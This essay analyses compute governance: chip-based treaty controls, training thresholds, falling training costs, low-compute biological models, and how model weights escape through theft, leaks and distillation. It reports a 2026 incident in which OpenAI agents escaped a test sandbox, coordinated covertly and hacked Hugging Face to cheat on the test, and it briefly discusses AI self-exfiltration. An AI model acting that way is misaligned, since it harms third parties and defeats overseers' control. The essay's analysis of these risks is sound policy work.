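# What controls on AI chips cannot stop: stolen models, cheaper training and existing hardware

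## Why some proposals control chips and buildings instead of software

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers of the most capable systems need large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that knows where those chips are and how they are used has some influence over what anyone can build with them. Mild forms already exist. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers want to go much further, with treaties under which inspectors would count chips, confine them to declared buildings and track new ones from the factory.

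The stricter proposals have become more attractive as AI systems have become better at breaking into computers, because counting the machines in a locked hall does not depend on secure software. But a regime based on such counts can fail even if nobody deceives an inspector, since someone may copy a finished model, find a way to train one with fewer chips, or use chips that nobody registered. How long the regime would hold, and whether the time gained would justify the burden, depends on quantities that we can estimate at least roughly for a specific proposal.

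### Making a model and running one

A modern language model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone with a copy of the list has the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in today's systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. Computers set the weights through *training*, in which they run the model on an enormous body of data, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat the process a great many times.

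The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, a 3 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

*Inference* means running a model after training, such as to answer a question. Each use takes far less computation than training. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token therefore needs about 2×10^11 FLOP for each token, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes as much computation as generating five trillion tokens. An organisation may therefore need a huge installation to train a model but only a small one to run it.

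*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to teach it a specialty or change its behaviour, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. Scher and colleagues propose capping it at 10^23 FLOP for existing models, about a thirtieth of the computation originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. They use the term "post-training", which covers every kind of later training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

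The last term, *H100-equivalent*, means any quantity of hardware with the same computing speed as one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues set that speed at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses 8-bit numbers instead, on which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H100 counts as one unit under either definition, but a chip of another design can count for more under one than the other, so two accurate counts of the same hardware may differ.

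### Why chips are easier to control than code

The usual argument for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so a person can give away a copy at almost no cost and still have the original. Computing power, however, comes from chips. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and someone has to manufacture each additional one.

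Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of computing power that a regulator can use. It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large data centre with a large electricity supply. It is excludable, meaning a seller or a state can stop a particular buyer from getting it. It is quantifiable, because counting chips and operations is much easier than measuring how dangerous an algorithm is. Its supply is concentrated, because very few firms make the chips.

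Larger data centres are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues think that one with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

The concentration of supply is clearer. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips come from a generation of TSMC's manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Those plants need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and TechInsights' *Top IC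 Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* calls the Dutch company ASML "the world's only supplier" of them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

Each of these is a physical chokepoint, meaning a material thing that AI development needs and few parties control. Inspectors could count most of the AI chips the world produced this year by visiting a handful of sites. They could not count all of them, because Google, Amazon and AMD have their own AI chips and China has a domestic supply chain that already makes some notable ones. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period of concentrated production is ending, and that the more elaborate technical controls may take about as long to develop as that period will last.

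Sastry and colleagues list several limits to hardware controls, including better algorithms, better chips, specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little computation, and the incentive that any control creates to evade it. They also warn that compute controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power, so they recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated. That advice is hard to reconcile with a treaty that has to account for small clusters.

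### Why send inspectors

The legal thresholds in force today depend on developers to report their computing use honestly. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as having high-impact capabilities, and its developer has further duties. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that none included an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report.

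One remedy is to use the hardware itself for monitoring and control. Servers around the world could verify a chip's location by timing its responses to their signals. The chip could also keep a running total of its operations, or work only with a valid licence. A monitor could use a data centre's power use and network traffic to infer whether it was training a model. Engineers have built parts of this, and software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperated.

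A treaty has to work when the owner of the hardware does not cooperate, and the remote methods are weak in that situation. Ansari reports that nobody has systematically tested those classifiers against an operator who disguises the workload. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but their designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can access them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the location check depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop secure on-chip meters, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough.

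Better engineering might fix these particular weaknesses. A more general worry is that attackers may come to outmatch defenders on all kinds of computer systems. A regime's choice of digital safeguard would then matter little, because its licences, logs, chip register and access rules are all stored on computers, and an attacker who can get into any computer can forge or alter them all.

An event in July 2026 made this easier to believe. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* relays OpenAI's explanation that they were looking for information they could use to cheat on the test. No employee had told them to do it, and no employee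 knew about it for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents (running copies of its models that act on their own) apart from one another. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that they found a way to communicate and that some 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

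One incident does not show that attack beats defence everywhere. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and Hugging Face's own AI-based detection tools were the first to flag the intrusion. But a digitally enforced treaty would rely on something similar to what failed here, a software barrier with one narrow permitted channel, run by a leading AI company. The company had early warning signs and did not understand what they meant. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

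A *breach-resistant regime* is a set of rules that keeps working even if attackers can break into any computer system it uses. Physical controls help because an attacker would have to do more than change data to defeat them. Someone on another continent may be able to alter a database entry that records 5,000 chips in a hall, but an inspector who walks in and counts the chips will still get the right number, and the mismatch is itself a sign of tampering. If inspectors cut a hall's electricity, no training can happen there, whatever its logs contain. A production count at the factory gate gives a total against which to check later declarations, and there are few enough gates that a state can post people at them.

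Scher and Thiergart add the practical reason that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the technical mechanisms in their survey need years of research first. Giving inspectors more access can often make up for tools that do not exist yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar work at nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals.

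The precedent also shows that physical controls can depend on computers and networks, since a surveillance camera is a computer and the agency's sensors send their data over networks. Inspectors are another weakness, because a host government can deceive or bribe them. Ansari's standard seems right here. Verification hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that somebody will find. Physical controls meet that standard more easily than software controls, because a cheat usually has to be on the site with tools, where other people may notice.

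Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Measuring their power use does not settle the question either, because a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as training a model. Ansari knows of no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. To learn more, inspectors have to examine the operator's code and rerun parts of it. The alternative is to restrict the hardware. One promising restriction is to connect the chips only with slow cables. Training with the methods of 2025 needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so chips connected this way can answer questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. If nothing else gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

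### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to turn these ideas into treaty language. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation that regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They want to prevent anyone from building such a system until it can be done safely, which they think may take decades. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition and would each verify compliance independently. Scher and colleagues ask for physical access because the parties would not trust one another and because they expect owners to be able to bypass the security of current chips. The draft is a useful test case because it gives exact numbers and comes close to a breach-resistant regime, although it did not start from the premise that every computer is open to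 attack.

The proposed agreement centers on two training thresholds, with a separate limit for further training of models that predate it. The right-hand column below shows how long each amount of computation would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The durations follow their assumption that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed. At 16 bits, every duration would double.

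| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would hand over its training code and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The threshold for the ban is low enough that DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it threefold, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because they judged models below it to be safe with the algorithms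 of the time and wanted a margin in case the algorithms improved.

Under the second element, the limit on chips, any group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Two standard eight-chip servers would stay within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. Chips at different addresses would count as one group if fast connections link them or if they work on a task together. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. A lower limit would cover more groups of chips, but Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

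Monitoring of new chips would start with the fabrication of processors and memory and continue through packaging, testing, sale and installation. Any plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap annual production so that no member could build up a stock, leave the agreement and race ahead.

The draft's last main element restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. If this research continued, capabilities could keep rising even if every training run stayed under the thresholds. This restriction is the least physical part of the regime. The ideas in a field aren't all kept in one place, so enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence work and penalties. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the small number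 of people with the relevant skills, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands.

If it worked as written, the agreement would stop large new training runs. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's training on a permitted cluster of 16 H100s would take six years. A violator who wanted to finish sooner would need more chips, which would make the project easier to find. On the same assumptions, about 1,300 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in three months. A run ten times larger would need 13,000, a cluster that intelligence services could probably locate. Smaller banned runs would be harder to detect. About 130 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would find a cluster eight times that size.

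They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but conceded that governments had no will to do so. They also acknowledged three gaps that inspecting declared buildings cannot close. Someone who already has a capable model's weights can run the model, and retrain it to some extent, without a large training run. The computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models every year unless the restrictions on research hold. Finally, Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a count of chips leaving factories after that date would not include them.

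## Deciding which dangers a limit on computing power can reach

How much these gaps matter depends on which harm a regime's designers want to prevent and who might cause it. A limit of 16 H100s could for years keep a small company from training a large general-purpose model, but it would not stop a chemist from running a molecule-design program on one machine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists five questions for regulators: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure about those models, what level should cause concern, and what to require above that level. A figure such as 10^24 FLOP is an answer only to the fourth, and regulators can't judge whether it is a good one until they have settled the first two.

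### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of who gets a dangerous capability and when. A developer that spends i dollars can buy b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h reflects the price of hardware. Training with those operations produces an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a reflects the efficiency of the training methods. Together, these give p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware gets cheaper and methods get better, so the same money buys more performance every year.

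Performance here means a measured score, such as how often a model wrongly predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model acquires a given capability, which they call Capability X, once its performance passes a certain level.

The cost of reaching Capability X then falls, so more people can reach it (the *access effect*). At the same time, anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, so the largest spenders reach capabilities that nobody had before (the *performance effect*).

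Suppose that Capability X costs $100 million at first, which only a leading company can afford. A smaller company can spend $2.2 million and a group of hobbyists $49,000. Pilz and colleagues report that the operations a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At those rates, over three years, cheaper hardware cuts the cost by a factor of 2.8 and better methods by a factor of 16, or about 45 together.

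| Years from the start | Cost of Capability X | Who can train it | Cost, at the start, of matching the leader's latest $100 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | The leading company | $100 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million | The smaller company too | $4.5 billion |
| 6 | $49,000 | The hobbyists too | $205 billion |

The table's rate for methods comes from image recognition, so the table illustrates the mechanism but does not forecast costs for language models. Actual training costs have fallen steeply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

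Chip controls affect only one of the two factors, the amount of hardware. If they froze the hardware each group could use, better methods would still cut the computation needed for Capability X by a factor of 256 in six years.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually develop dangerous capabilities first, and everyone else will get them later. They want governments to use this interval, which they call the critical period, to make leading developers test their models and share the results, to build defences, and to restrict other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that governments may sometimes want to lengthen the period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power. Leading developers' better models could help with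 defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The simple version of the model makes three assumptions that aren't quite true: spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and people use only models they trained themselves. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. Both trends widen those developers' lead. But if a model's weights are published or stolen, the developer immediately loses its lead for that model, however much it cost to train.

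The lead also shrinks if the leaders reach a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so further spending on that task brought almost no improvement and others caught up. A treaty that bans large training runs would impose a similar ceiling by law. Developers who obeyed it would stop improving, while better methods would keep lowering the cost for those who cheated, unless the restrictions on research held. Pilz and colleagues likewise say that during a long pause in development, the access effect would gradually let more actors build the dangerous models. Developers who obeyed the treaty could still run many more copies of the models they already had, which would help somewhat in defence.

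In some fields, even a large advantage may not be enough to defend against a less capable attacker. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The results varied widely between military technologies, and missiles probably favour the attacker. Biology may too, since a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. For a harm like this, when a hostile actor first gets the capability matters much more than how far ahead the leaders are by then.

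### Harms that need one copy and harms that need thousands

An actor's supply of chips limits both how large a model it can train and how many copies of a finished model it can run at once. Some harms need only one copy, which might talk a user through producing a toxic agent or find a serious flaw in a widely used program. Other harms depend on the number of copies, because an attacker running many in parallel could work faster or on a larger scale. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, gives the examples of manipulating financial markets, flooding websites with traffic and tailoring disinformation to individual readers.

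Chip controls work far better against harms that require many copies of a model than against those a single copy can cause. If a regime cuts a group's hardware from enough for 10,000 copies to enough for 100, a campaign that would have kept all 10,000 busy for a week takes 100 weeks. By then, the election is over or the victims have repaired their software. But a job that one copy can finish in a week still takes a week. To prevent it, the regime would have to leave the group unable to run the model at all, and a few chips are enough to run it.

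The number of victims is a poor guide to how many copies of a model an attack needs. Malicious software can spread through thousands of networks using the victims' own machines, so a single copy of the model that wrote it might be enough. A real attack may also use more copies than it needs. Some 700 agents took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, but perhaps far fewer could have done it. It is more useful for an assessor to estimate how much harm an attacker could still do with a hundredth of the copies, and how much longer it would take.

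Scher and colleagues want to prevent the creation of superintelligence. That danger looks more like a volume harm if it takes large training runs and a great many experiments, and limits on chips are most effective in that case. The limits would be much less effective if a small group could build superintelligence by retraining a stolen model.

Other controls can still limit the harms that one copy of a model can cause. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI in biological research, stresses that the risk depends on the model's capabilities, the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and safeguards. Somebody with a design for a pathogen still has to make it. A firm that screens its DNA orders may stop an attempt that counting chips would never have revealed. Locking up materials is also a physical control, just as locking a data centre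 is.

### Specialised models that need little computation

AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. That is a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year, according to Pilz and colleagues. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would take less than two hours on the 16 H100s that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, and little more than a day on a single H100. Pilz and colleagues think that similar design tools could play a crucial part in developing a weapon.

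Researchers had a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, including known chemical agents and new compounds that the program predicted would be at least as deadly. An attacker would still have had to make the substance, but no plausible limit on chips would have prevented the search.

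The 2023 US executive order tried to cover such models with a lower threshold. Developers had to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Heim and Koessler mention one model estimated to have passed the lower threshold by July 2024. AlphaFold would have fallen short of it by a factor of a thousand.

Heim and Koessler doubt that a computing threshold suits biological tools. These tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover the risky ones would also cover many laboratories. Data quality matters more for them than for language models, and there is less evidence that more computation reliably makes them more capable. Heim and Koessler are less sceptical about thresholds for large language models for biology, which handle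 many tasks and may behave more like general-purpose models.

The American biological rule ended when the order was revoked, and the survey of threshold laws in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists no successor. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models and is 100,000 times AlphaFold's training compute.

Controlling the data may work better. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that researchers train models on the most hazardous pathogen data only in isolated computing environments with no inbound internet connection, and that they be prevented from removing the models' raw weights. This could cover a model of any size, as long as the dangerous data are not already public. It also depends on computer security, so if the regime has to resist breaches, the isolation would have to be physical.

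### Better answers from the same training

A training threshold covers only the operations used to train a model, not those used to produce each answer. Yet the same weights can give better answers if the model reasons at length first, or if the user runs it many times on one problem and keeps the best attempt.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts only help a user who can recognise the right answer. Checking is quick when a program either works or crashes, but slow and expensive when someone has to test a biological design in a laboratory.

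Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at inference, though this hundredfold saving is an illustration. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports smaller gains from improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and prompting methods. Many improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and some as much as more than twenty times. Heim and Koessler expected these techniques to keep improving, but not enough to let a model skip several generations, and suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for them. That margin now looks small, because they were writing in mid-2024, before models trained to reason at length became common.

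Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the British guidelines all omit inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. That would be hard because developers rarely publish the figures and, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, less is known about how inference translates into capability.

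A limit on chips works better here than a limit on training, because long reasoning also uses chips. A group that makes 100 attempts at every problem can work on only a hundredth as many problems with the same hardware. That greatly reduces what a disinformation campaign can produce, but it only delays someone who needs one good answer.

### Whether training compute measures risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any fixed threshold to work. Better data and training methods have allowed small models to overtake large ones. Her examples include Aya 23, which has 8 billion weights and easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. (This compares the sizes of the models and not their training compute. A small model can use a lot of computation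 if its developer trains it on enough text, so the example is weaker than it looks.)

Hooker also points out that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Legislators therefore had no clear reason to choose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number, and they left gaps in the rules for counting them. Some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, occur in models trained with far less computation than either figure. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less computation.

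Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Training compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They defend it only as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, an outsider can check it, and reducing it usually makes the model worse. Regulators can then examine the models above the threshold and relax the requirements for those that turn out to be harmless, which EU law allows. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so regulators would at least be examining the right models.

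This seems a good answer for a reporting law, under which the developer of a harmless model faces only some paperwork and testing. It does not work for a treaty that prohibits everything above one threshold and ignores everything below another, because nobody looks more closely at a run that doesn't have to be reported. Heim and Koessler also think that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, but the draft agreement sets its outright ban at a level that dozens of existing models had already passed. A defender of the draft could reply that testing comes too late if the finished model is uncontrollable. That is a reason to accept a crude measure against that danger only, and the assessor should not credit the same threshold with preventing biological or criminal misuse.

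Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentile of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26, so a fixed threshold could leave regulators with many models to review. But a percentile-based threshold rises as models grow, so a model that needed scrutiny one year could escape it the next without becoming any safer. A regime meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold as training methods improve.

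### Matching actors to routes

The table below rates how much a regime like the draft agreement would hinder four kinds of actor. "Copying" covers both obtaining a finished model's weights and running them. "Cheap training" is building a new model with too little computation to attract attention. "Hidden chips" are any that the regime has failed to register. The ratings are judgements and assume the actor is willing to break the rules.

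| Actor | Copying | Retraining | Cheap training | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Weak: it can attempt theft and needs few chips to run one copy | Weak for small changes; moderate for large ones, which need more chips | Moderate: it can fund secret research into better methods | Moderate: it can shield a site from inspectors, but foreign intelligence may find a large one |
| Company | Weak if the weights are public; otherwise it risks prosecution for theft | Moderate: inspectors know where it is and staff may report it | Moderate: it has the skills, but also a business to lose | Strong: purchases, power use and employees can all expose it |
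| Criminal group | Weak once weights leak, especially for harms that need one copy | Weak for small changes | Strong for general models at first, then weaker as costs fall | Moderate for a small cluster; strong for a large one |
| Individual | Weak if the weights are public; theft is usually too difficult | Weak for small changes; money limits larger ones | Strong for general models; weak for small specialised ones | Strong: few people could afford even a cluster within the limit |

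## How model weights escape and why they cannot be recalled

The ratings for copying in that table depend on how an actor gets hold of a finished model. An outsider may break in and take the weights, an employee may carry them out, or the developer may publish them. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions through ordinary accounts and training another model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*.

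### What it takes to stop a thief

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, examines what a developer would have to do to prevent theft. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who took the weights would avoid that expense and would need only the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture contains much less information than the weights and is harder to keep secret. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

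RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 kinds of attack, ranging from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and found real cases of the vast majority of them. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples | Independent layers of defence |
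|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups with other priorities | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 4 |
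| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools | 8 |

RAND says that an SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the attacks in its row, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of those in its own. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts disagreed widely about these upper levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

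SL5 was still a goal in 2026. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), appeared in May. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the lead author of RAND's study, calls for a national programme to reach SL5 and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, a given level of protection will become less effective over time, because a criminal group may acquire abilities that RAND's experts expected only from states.

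A developer's claim to have reached a certain security level needs careful reading. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to judge which real systems meet the requirements, and it did not intend its lists of measures as a compliance standard. An assessor could ask which kind of attacker the outside testers imitated, how close they came to the weights, and whether any started with an employee's access.

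### Insiders and governments

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The SL2 measures do not address them, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, the developer cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes the rest work through software that lets them use the model without reading out the file. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

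An employee can also leave with only knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, which can be kept in a single file, these are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A thief who gets the know-how without the weights still has to train a model, so chip controls remain useful against him, but he will need fewer chips than he would without the know-how.

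Under a treaty, the developer's own government may want a secret copy of the weights. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that has to work covertly, but it warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Such a government may not need to break in, since it can put its own people on the staff or order the company to hand them over.

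AI systems may eventually become another kind of insider. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers systems that can copy their own weights to new servers and acquire computing power without human help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a different goal, but they took some of the steps that such an escape would involve.

### Thefts on the public record

As of December 2026, there is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems, but there have been leaks. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

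The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Fireworks discovered a first intrusion on 6 October 2026, in which a financially motivated criminal group took billing information and access credentials. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines and obtained datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the first group in some cases reached unfinished models. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks named model weights among the compromised data. Neither outlet mentions a frontier model. The case still matters to any developer that lets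 other companies host its weights, because the second group of attackers got in through a supplier.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) took a leak involving Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released, as a sign that the company's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. That judgement concerns Anthropic's general practices and isn't evidence that the weights left the company.

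The lack of a recorded theft is some evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights, since they would probably try to sell or use them and so attract attention. It is little evidence that states have not. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned about the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of, and sophisticated intruders usually remain inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so the victim has no missing file to notice.

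### Copying a model by asking it questions

AI companies routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The larger model answers a huge number of questions, and the developer trains the smaller one to give similar answers. A competitor with only a customer's access can do much the same thing without seeing the weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of doing this to its Claude models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports the company's count of more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. An enthusiastic legitimate user might also reach that number, so a simple cap on each account would not have prevented it.

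Three American security agencies made a broader accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the same three companies and also Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it has greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it omits the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

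The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it named, and the agencies serve a government that is trying to stay ahead of China. Computer Weekly also points out that American developers face widespread accusations of training on other people's data without permission. The figures measure how much the Chinese companies took, but not how much it helped them.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the models they are copied from. This is probably because the new model learns only from the answers that somebody collected. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports the agencies' view that distillation has nevertheless narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Both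 can be true, since a flawed copy of a much better model may still be better than what a company could have built alone.

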